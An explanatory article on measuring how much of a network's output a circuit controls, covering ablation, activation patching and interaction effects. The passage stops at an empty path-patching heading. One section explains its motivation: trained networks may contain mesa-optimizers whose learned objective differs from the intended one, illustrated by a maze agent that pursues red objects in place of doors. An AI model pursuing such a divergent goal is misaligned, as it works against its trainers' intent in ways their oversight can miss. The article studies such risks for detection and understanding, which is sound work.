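# Measuring how much of a neural network's output one circuit controls

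## What a circuit is and what a share of control would mean

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called parameters, are set by an automatic training procedure. Its designers do not know in advance how it arrives at a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the computations inside the network. Much of this work consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with carrying out one behavior. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

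Researchers often report a percentage with a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described a circuit of 26 components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that it achieves 87% of the full model's performance on a small grammatical task. The 87% comes from one experiment, in which the researchers switched off certain parts of the network and left others running. A different experiment on the same circuit can give a different number, so the result does not quite mean that the circuit controls 87% of the output and the rest of the network controls the other 13%.

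### How a transformer arrives at an output

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents the token at each position as a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then add to that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after the last layer L is

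h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of block that make up a layer.

An attention block moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Each head does two separable things. First, it forms a query from the stream at the current position and compares it with a key from each position up to and including the current one. The resulting weights determine where the head reads, and researchers say that it "attends" to the positions with high weights. Second, the head copies a transformed version of what it reads into the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms what the stream already holds at each position separately.

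At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Apart from a rescaling step, the map from stream to logits is linear, so each vector a component has written adds some amount to each logit or subtracts some amount from it. These amounts don't fully show what each component contributed, because a head's output depends on what earlier components wrote to the stream. Removing one term from the sum may therefore change later terms too.

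Most work on circuits measures behavior by the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to most others, partly because a component that raises both scores equally drops out of the subtraction. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, whereas probability is not, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn that damage that only lowers the wrong answer's score looks like an improvement. A share stated in logit differences is a share of the model's preference for one particular answer over another, such as "Mary" over "John", so it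 leaves out components that only made a name likely to be the next word.

### The network as a causal graph

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the network's own computation as a causal graph. The input is the cause, the output is the effect, and each component is a mediator through which some of the influence passes. To measure a component, a researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with the component forced to some other value, and takes the difference:

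effect of z = m(x, z = z₁) − m(x, do(z = z₂))

Here m is the measure of behavior, x is the input, z₁ is the value the component takes when left alone, and z₂ is the value the researcher imposes. The "do" marks a value set from outside rather than computed by the network. A researcher can set any component exactly and repeat the run on the same input as often as necessary, which few sciences allow. The hard part is choosing z₂. Mueller and colleagues mention zero, an average over many inputs, and the component's value on another input that has a different answer. The measured effect is always relative to the alternative chosen.

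When the imposed value comes from another input, researchers usually pair a clean prompt, which elicits the behavior, with a closely matched counterfactual prompt, on which the behavior is absent or different. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which changes the answer from Paris to Rome but keeps the form of the sentence. Such a pair can reveal only components whose activity differs between the two prompts. A component that encodes that the answer must be a city has the same value on both, so swapping that value has no effect, however much the answer depends on it.

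The pair of prompts also defines the total effect, the whole of which a circuit could have a share. It is the difference between the output on the clean prompt and the output on the counterfactual one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe the aim of much interpretability work as isolating how much of the total effect flows through each component. Shares in the ordinary sense should add up to the whole, but the measured effects of separate components may not, because one component's effect can depend on what the others are doing at the time. This dependence is called an interaction effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the usual measurement of a single component already includes it.

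### Indirect object identification

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has become a standard test case for these measurements. It performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. The counterfactual prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so the grammar stays the same but no name occurs twice and no single answer is right.

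A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads whose behavior matches these steps, along with others they had not expected, and sorted all 26 into seven groups. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting both layers and heads from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
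| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, read the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
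| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the end, attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little normally, but take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The name movers write the answer, but other heads determine which answer they write. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the output of the four S-inhibition heads with their output on sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" now exceeded the logit for "Mary" by almost as much as it had previously fallen short. The name movers were still copying a name, but it was the wrong name. If control means writing to the output, most of it belongs to the name movers. If it means being able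 to reverse the output, the S-inhibition heads arguably have at least as much, and giving both groups full credit would count the same effect twice.

The negative name movers complicate this further because they lower the logit difference. The researchers speculate that this may hedge against confident mistakes. When some parts subtract from a score, the parts that add to it must total more than 100% of the result, so a "share" can no longer be read as a fraction of a whole.

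The 87% also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues switched off heads but left every MLP block running, so the figure describes what the circuit's heads achieve with the MLPs intact and does not measure the MLPs' share. When they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all. The account of the heads is also incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that inputs left out of the circuit change how the S-inhibition heads read information about the repeated name. Without those inputs, the circuit's heads can produce the wrong answer.

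### Why anyone wants to know the share

The interest in measuring control comes from a worry about circuits that matter more than the one GPT-2 small uses to pick a name. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They thought that many networks of the time were better described as collections of highly tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb fitted to the situations covered in training. But training can also produce a network that runs its own search, which they call a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of that search may differ from the one the trainers intended.

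Their example is an agent that learns to reach the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so the training record is consistent with either goal. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door. A fixed rule can also fail in a new maze, but search is more worrying because it can find effective ways to pursue its objective, whatever that is, in situations that training never covered.

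Researchers disagree about whether a network would contain such a thing as a distinct part. Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimizer is a whole network running an optimization process, not a smaller agent inside it. *clarifying mesa optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, predicts that optimization in current architectures will sit inside a complicated stack of heuristics, with no separate module and no clear threshold at which it begins. It compares this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and plays from habits shaped by earlier calculation. But researchers have begun to identify planning components in trained networks, and in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present a Sokoban-playing network as a concrete mesa-optimizer (Sokoban is a puzzle game).

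Suppose a network consists mostly of heuristics but has some components that plan toward a goal. Knowing that it plans is then not enough to judge the risk, because a bad objective in the planning components is more dangerous the more often they determine the network's final action. A small share of control on familiar inputs is only partly reassuring, since the heuristics may fail in unfamiliar situations where the planner still works.

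### A toy network

With a real network it is hard to tell whether a disagreement over shares comes from poor measurements or from the question itself. An invented network with known numbers removes the first possibility. Let it have three components: a set of rules R, a planner P and a backup B. A score records how strongly the network favors a certain action, much as the logit difference records its preference for "Mary". R gives 4 points and P adds 6. B adds 5, but only when P is absent, and adds nothing while P is working. If r, p and b stand for 1 when the component is present and 0 when it is not, then

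score = 4r + 6p + 5b(1 − p)

| Components present | Score |
|---|---|
| R, P and B (the intact network) | 10 |
| R and P | 10 |
| R and B | 9 |
| P and B | 6 |
| P only | 6 |
| B only | 5 |
| R only | 4 |
| None | 0 |

B corresponds to the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues use a similar example, in which two identical circuits run side by side and either one is enough for the behavior. Finding only one would explain the performance but miss half of the mechanism. In the toy network the two are not quite equal, so losing P changes the score slightly.

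The table contains every fact about this network, so no further experiment could add to it. Removing P from the intact network lowers the score from 10 to 9. Removing P from a network that has already lost B lowers it from 10 to 4. What share of the intact score does P have?

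## Ablation and what is lost when a component is removed

The most direct way to answer is to take P out and see how far the score falls. Researchers call this ablation. A component's ablation effect is the intact network's score minus the score with the component ablated, and dividing the effect by the intact score gives the removal share:

removal share = (intact score − ablated score) / intact score

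The removal share of the planner, P, is (10 − 9)/10, or 10%. R's is 40%, since the score without R is 6, and B's is 0%. R's share is four times P's even though R adds fewer points, and the three shares total 50%. A removal share can be negative if the component was lowering the score, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do.

In the toy network, the formula represents a component's absence as 0. A real network has no such setting, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's output.

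### Four values to put in a component's place

| Kind of ablation | Value inserted | Question it answers | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How well does the network do if the component writes nothing? | Zero may be far from anything the component normally writes, so later layers receive a signal that never occurred in training |
| Mean | The component's average output over many inputs | How much does the variation from input to input matter? | The constant part of the output stays in place, and an average of several distinct outputs may resemble none of them |
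| Resample | The component's output on another input, drawn at random | How well does the network do if this output belongs to an unrelated input? | The new value brings in false information as well as removing the true |
| Optimal | The constant that leaves the network performing best | How well can the rest of the network do with no information from this component? | The search may find a constant that sets off mechanisms the network does not normally use |

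Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation because they thought the other kinds of ablation mix two sources of damage. The first is deletion, in which later layers lose the information about the input that the component's output held. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the inserted value carries information of its own that misleads later layers. This value may lead the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may contradict what other components have written. The network did not encounter such contradictions in training.

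The IOI circuit shows roughly how much spoofing can add. Wang and colleagues swapped the S-inhibition heads' output, which took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. Counted as a removal, that would be a share of 6.71/3.55, or 189%. A model with no information about which name occurs twice would score the two names about equally on average, which would be a share of 100%. The other 89 points come from false information. Random resampling is milder than this deliberate swap, but the values it inserts still describe some other sentence.

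Optimal ablation keeps deletion complete and makes spoofing as small as a constant allows. In Li and Janson's definition, the inserted value is

a* = arg min over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on input X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. The average runs over inputs from the task. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. In theory, no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and the average loss over random draws can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

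The measured effect of removing a component depends heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect under resampling and 33.0% of the effect under mean ablation. All four methods remove all the information about the input that the component passes to later layers, so a difference in lost information can't explain the gap. They attribute the whole gap to spoofing, which would then account for about nine tenths of the effect of zero ablation for a typical component.

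They acknowledge that the best constant may work by activating a mechanism that the model was not using for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms waste capacity. However, GPT-2 small has spare mechanisms for IOI, called backup name movers.

Replacing a component's output with an uninformative value still changes the residual stream, and some parts of a network may be fragile to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers that combine attention blocks with blocks called Mamba mixers. For each block, they compared mean ablation with a scrambled version that made the same changes to the stream but shuffled which entries received them. The scrambled disturbance had the same size and occurred in the same place, but it had no relation to what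 the block had computed.

In the smallest model, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points over 50,000 images, and the scrambled version lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Some differences cancel out in that average, since the gap between the real and scrambled drops for individual blocks was typically about a fifth of the drop itself. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary image transformer, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than scrambled ablation, so the test can detect lost content where there is some. In the MambaVision models, the ranking of single blocks by ablation effect mostly reflects how fragile the network is at each point.

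The size of the disturbance also helps explain why resampling tends to look worse than mean ablation. Resampling replaces a component's output with another independent draw, while mean ablation replaces it with the mean. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw around its mean, so resampling's disturbance is about √2 (1.4) times as large. Kousar and Zia found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less in none.

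### The super weight

A component can have a removal share near 100% without having almost complete control of the output. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one parameter from an early MLP block ruins Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They call this parameter a super weight. Setting it to zero lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 73.51% to 0.52%, a removal share of 99%. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other parameters, average accuracy on seven tests fell by less than one point.

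The super weight does not choose the model's words, however. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as probable, the period five times and the comma ten times. If the weight chose between "cold" and other descriptions of winter, removing it should make another description more likely, but the model produces filler words and punctuation whatever the prompt.

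The mechanism supports the same conclusion. The super weight helps produce one enormous number in the residual stream, which keeps its position and size through the later layers regardless of the prompt. Because the number is the same for every prompt, later layers cannot use it to determine which answer a particular prompt calls for. This argument covers only part of the effect, though. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the enormous number, the model regained about 42% of the accuracy it had lost. They did not identify how removing the weight caused the rest of the loss.

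Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already described these enormous numbers. In Llama-2-7B they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 numbers that make up the stream at one layer for a short text, the largest about 10,000 times the median. They tried two ablations on the same four numbers:

| Llama-2-7B | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
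| Intact | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 68.94% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so zero ablation destroys the model's ability and mean ablation does nothing. The model needs a very large number to be present but doesn't use the slight variation in that number from text to text. Optimal ablation should also have almost no effect, since it can't do more damage than mean ablation. By Li and Janson's definitions, the collapse under zero ablation would count as spoofing, even though the model has lost something it cannot work without. That classification is acceptable for studying what information a component passes to the rest of the network, but not for deciding which parts can safely be deleted to make a model smaller.

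A constant can matter this much because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing relevant to read. Many heads then attend to the tokens that carry massive activations, often the first token of the text. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. According to one account, summarized in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a sink absorbs surplus attention while adding nothing to the head's output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token in LLaMA3 8B stopped attention sinks from forming at any depth.

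Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) narrowed the claim in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* by repeating the comparison on many more models, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B, and they found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Setting the activations to their mean instead did almost no harm in any model.

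In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations Yu and colleagues published. In five others, they zeroed the largest parameters instead and saw no effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a super weight need not be among the largest parameters, and Yu and colleagues found theirs by the spikes these weights produce.

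The confirmed cases also show that a removal share depends heavily on how behavior is measured. In OLMo-7B, removing two super weights raised perplexity more than 4,000-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, a removal share of 17%. A badly damaged model can still often assign the correct answer a higher probability than the other three choices.

The parameters whose removal did the most damage turned out to be poor targets for training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked 100 to 8,192 parameters in the smaller OLMo-1B and kept the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy on the science test dropped from about 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen parameters in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

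### Needing a component and being steered by it

A network depends on a component if removing it makes the network's output worse. A component steers the network if changing its value within its normal range changes which output the network gives. Llama-7B depends on its super weight, but there is little sign that the super weight steers it. The S-inhibition heads steer GPT-2 small, since swapping their values reversed its answer.

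A component can also have a small removal share and still determine which action a network chooses. Suppose that the planner P in the toy network gives its 6 points to whatever action its plan recommends, and that the rules R always give their 4 points to the same familiar action. When P recommends that action too, removing P lowers the action's score by only 1 point, because B adds points to the familiar action in P's place. P's removal share is therefore 10%. But if P recommends any other action, B stays inactive because P is still working, and that action wins by 6 points to 4.

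Circuits found in real models often include components that a task needs only because every task does, which is a milder version of the super weight problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used automated methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five language models. They then zeroed each circuit and measured the damage to every task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were found with one method, and by 5.4 points more with another. The circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, most of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads attended mainly to the start of the text, which is consistent with an attention sink.

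Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points. Shared components may still help determine the answer, since a head that finds the relevant word in any prompt is useful for many tasks. But a large drop in IOI accuracy after ablation is weak evidence that the ablated heads and blocks have anything to do with identifying indirect objects, unless the researcher also checks how much performance on other tasks drops.

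### When removal changes little

It is tempting to conclude from a small ablation effect that the component does little. For that to follow, the inserted value must really take away what the component supplied, and the rest of the network must go on doing what it did before. Mean ablation of a massive activation fails on the inserted value, which is nearly identical to the original. When another component can substitute for the missing one, the assumption that fails is that the rest of the network stays the same. In the toy network the substitute is B:

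measured effect of P = 6 supplied by P − 5 added by B = 1

Ablation correctly measures that the network without P scores 9, but the difference between that and the intact network's score is not P's contribution to the intact network. Later components in real language models also compensate for ablated ones in this way.

Removing components together can reveal effects that don't appear when they are removed one at a time. The toy network loses 6 points when P and B are removed together, but the separate losses add up to only 1. Kousar and Zia found a similar pattern in the smallest MambaVision model. Removing its six attention blocks one at a time lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points each, or about 3 in total, while removing all six at once lowered it by 20.6. Across the three model sizes, removing every block of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block drops.

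Several disturbances together may push a network past the point where its accuracy starts to fall quickly, so substitution is not the only possible reason for the extra damage. Scrambled disturbances of the same size, applied to the same blocks, also did more damage together than separately, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. Most of the extra damage therefore seems to come from losing what the blocks had computed.

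It is hard to know which components to remove together. Kousar and Zia could test all 66 pairs of the model's 12 blocks, and found nine pairs whose joint removal harmed performance significantly more than the two separate removals combined. In every case the two blocks were of the same type. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still not reveal a function that any one of three heads can perform alone.

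## Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching resembles resample ablation, except that the replacement output comes from a closely matched prompt and not from one drawn at random. Zhang and Nanda describe the procedure as three runs of the network:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
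3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with its saved output from the first run. Let all later components recompute from the altered residual stream, and record the two logits again.

The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest. This is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients instead. The usual score for a component is

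score = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

where each term is the logit difference in the corresponding run. Suppose that "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 on the clean prompt and trails it by 4 on the counterfactual one, and that after the patch it trails by only 2. The patch has then covered 2 of the 8 points between the prompts, for a score of 25%. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 100% means that it fully restored the clean answer.

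Like the removal share, this measure can be negative, and it can also exceed 100% if a patch overshoots the clean result, so it isn't strictly a share of control. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the denominator to handle prompts that the model gets wrong. On such a prompt, the clean logit difference can be lower than the counterfactual one, which makes the denominator negative. Without the correction, a patch that pushes the model toward the right answer would then give the component a negative score.

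### Noising and denoising

The steps above insert a clean output into the counterfactual run, which researchers call denoising. The reverse, called noising, inserts a counterfactual output into the clean run and measures how much of the behavior breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component's clean output is sufficient to restore the behavior, while noising tests whether that output is necessary to maintain it.

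To compare the two, let Y(input, component state) be the network's output on the given input when the researcher puts one component in the given state. Let a be the clean prompt and a′ the counterfactual prompt, and let M(a) be the state that component M takes on the clean prompt. Then

noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Both compare the same two states of M, but the rest of the network processes the clean prompt in the first line and the counterfactual prompt in the second.

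Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequences with two logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs, A and B, are on, while an OR gate needs only one. Suppose both inputs are on for the clean prompt and off for the counterfactual one.

| Gate | Both on (clean) | One on | Both off (counterfactual) | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
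| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The results for B are the same. In the AND gate, noising therefore assigns 100% of the output to each input, for a total of 200%, and denoising assigns nothing to either. The OR gate gives the opposite results, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither of its inputs matters.

Two components in a network form an AND gate when one depends on the other's output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the score for "Prize" if both words are present there. The counterfactual prompts consist of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron fully restores the completion because its saved value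 already reflects both words. A late component's denoising score therefore includes the contribution of the earlier components that fed it.

The toy network of rules R, planner P and backup B contains something close to an OR gate. Suppose all three are present on the clean prompt and absent on the counterfactual one, so the total effect is 10 points.

| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
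|---|---|---|
| R | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| P | 10 − 9 = 1 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| B | 10 − 10 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 15 |

P's share is 10% by noising, the same as its removal share, and 60% by denoising. R's share is 40% by either method because the points it adds do not depend on the other two.

### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned this disagreement into an equation. They borrow their terms from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that deals with mediators. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, and prove that

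noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction effect

interaction effect = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

where Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the two ordinary runs. For P in the toy network, the interaction effect is 10 − 6 − 9 + 0 = −5, which is exactly the 5 points that B adds when P is missing. It is +1 for each input of the AND gate and −1 for each input of the OR gate. A positive interaction means that the component does more when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means that it does less.

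The total effect also splits into three parts: the component's pure indirect effect, the effect of switching the prompt while the component stays in its counterfactual state (which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure direct effect), and the interaction. For P, this gives 6 + 9 − 5 = 10. The −5 depends jointly on P and the rest of the network, so there is no obvious reason to assign all of it to P, as noising does.

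The interaction disappears when later layers respond additively, meaning that the effect of changing the component and the effect of changing everything else simply add up. Otherwise its size depends on three things, as the following identity shows:

interaction effect = δ_M · H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the component. H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the states between the four runs, that measures the curvature of the later layers' response. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the response doesn't curve, and it tends to be small if the two prompts are very similar.

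The IOI heads fit this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs, using counterfactual prompts with three unrelated names. The three circuit heads in the last layer have only one MLP block after them, and their interaction effects are at most 0.021. Heads in layer 9 have many later components to interact with, and their interaction effects can exceed 2 points. The table gives one or two heads from most of the groups, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. The sums can be off by one in the last digit because of rounding.

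| Head | Group | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12th) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142nd) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4th) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20th) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1st) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2nd) |
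| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63rd) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5th) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62nd) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7th) |

Inserting head 9.9's clean output into the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Inserting its counterfactual output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels most of the pure effect (2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294). These effects are 72% and 8% of the model's normal logit difference of about 3.56.

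Noising head 9.6 slightly improves the model's performance, even though the head copies the correct name to the output. The negative name movers probably account for part of this improvement, since Wang and colleagues found that these heads lower the score less once the name movers are removed.

Noising under-ranks the name movers and their backups. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, and these four rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Denoising under-ranks the heads that detect the repeated name, which are the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 is by denoising.

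Denoising misses these heads because the counterfactual prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John". A name mover's saved output carries "Mary", so inserting it raises the score for "Mary" whatever the prompt. A duplicate token head's saved output carries only a signal about which name is repeated, and later heads can't use that signal if the prompt has no "Mary" to copy. The signal and the name are the two inputs to an AND gate, and denoising a duplicate token head supplies only the signal.

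These are averages, and individual prompts vary widely. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than its average. The two rankings of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a correlation of 0.51, and the correlation drops to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Test cases with known answers may hide the problem. Researchers check circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from written code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found no interaction effects in 99 of them.

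Which effect counts as "pure" depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean, so the pure effect can't simply be treated as the component's real contribution and the interaction as contamination. Swapping the labels turns every noising experiment into a denoising experiment. IOI has a natural clean prompt, because only one of its two prompts has a right answer, but either the Eiffel Tower prompt or the Colosseum prompt could be called clean. The term "natural indirect effect" is also used inconsistently. Judea Pearl, who defined it in 2001, used it for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect, whereas they use it for the noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't recommend subtracting the interaction, since denoising has failures of its own. They suggest measuring and reporting it, because a large interaction means that the component's effect depends heavily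 on what the rest of the network is doing.

### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can disagree even when there is no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzed a simplified network in which each component adds its own contribution to a total and the sign of the total decides the answer. Let c(x) be one component's contribution on input x. In a patch, the researcher takes the component's state from a donor input and inserts it into the run on a receiving input. In an ablation, the researcher deletes the contribution. The total on the receiving input then changes by

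patch: c(donor) − c(receiver)

ablation: −c(receiver)

Patching a component measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs, while ablating it measures the size of its contribution on one input. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small.

Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 on the receiving input and +1 on the donor input, and nothing else contributes. The total is −1 on the receiving input and +2 on the donor. Patching one component moves the receiving total from −1 to −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one component moves it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. A researcher might conclude from the patches that each component controls the decision, and from the ablations that neither does.

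No backup component is compensating here. The contributions simply add, the interaction effect is zero, and noising and denoising both give 1.5. The shares also agree in one sense, since each component accounts for half of the 3-point difference between the two inputs and half of the 1 point on the receiving input. Patching one component is enough to change the answer because it replaces a negative contribution with a large positive one, while ablation only removes the negative contribution.

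The two measures can also give different shares. A component that contributes the same amount on both inputs, such as one that encodes that the answer must be a city, can have a high level but has no contrast. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, found what look like milder cases in GPT-2 small. Given the text "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they fed head 5.6 a version of the input with the number garbled by random noise, this rate fell to 82.5%. When they fed the head a different number instead, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps the model recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number, which is true with either number.

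Khemais also looked for the disagreement in trained networks. The task was to look up a value in a list of key–value pairs. The prompt gave either the key itself or a fixed substitute, which the network had to translate back into the key before looking up the value, and a marker indicated which one followed. In one small transformer, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer on 85% of test pairs, with a median score of 104%. This made the block appear to have complete control of the decision, but when Khemais edited the weights to delete the same signal, the network still gave the right answer on 57% of the prompts that needed translation. Nearly all the wrong answers came from treating the substitute as the key itself.

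Some of those answers may have stayed the same because later components adapted. The theory assumes that deleting one contribution doesn't change the others. This is false for attention heads in a real transformer, because removing a head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the theory predicted the edited network's answers less accurately as these interactions grew (rank correlation −0.83). The distinction between contrast and level holds regardless, but the exact formulas apply only where interactions are small.

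### Path patching

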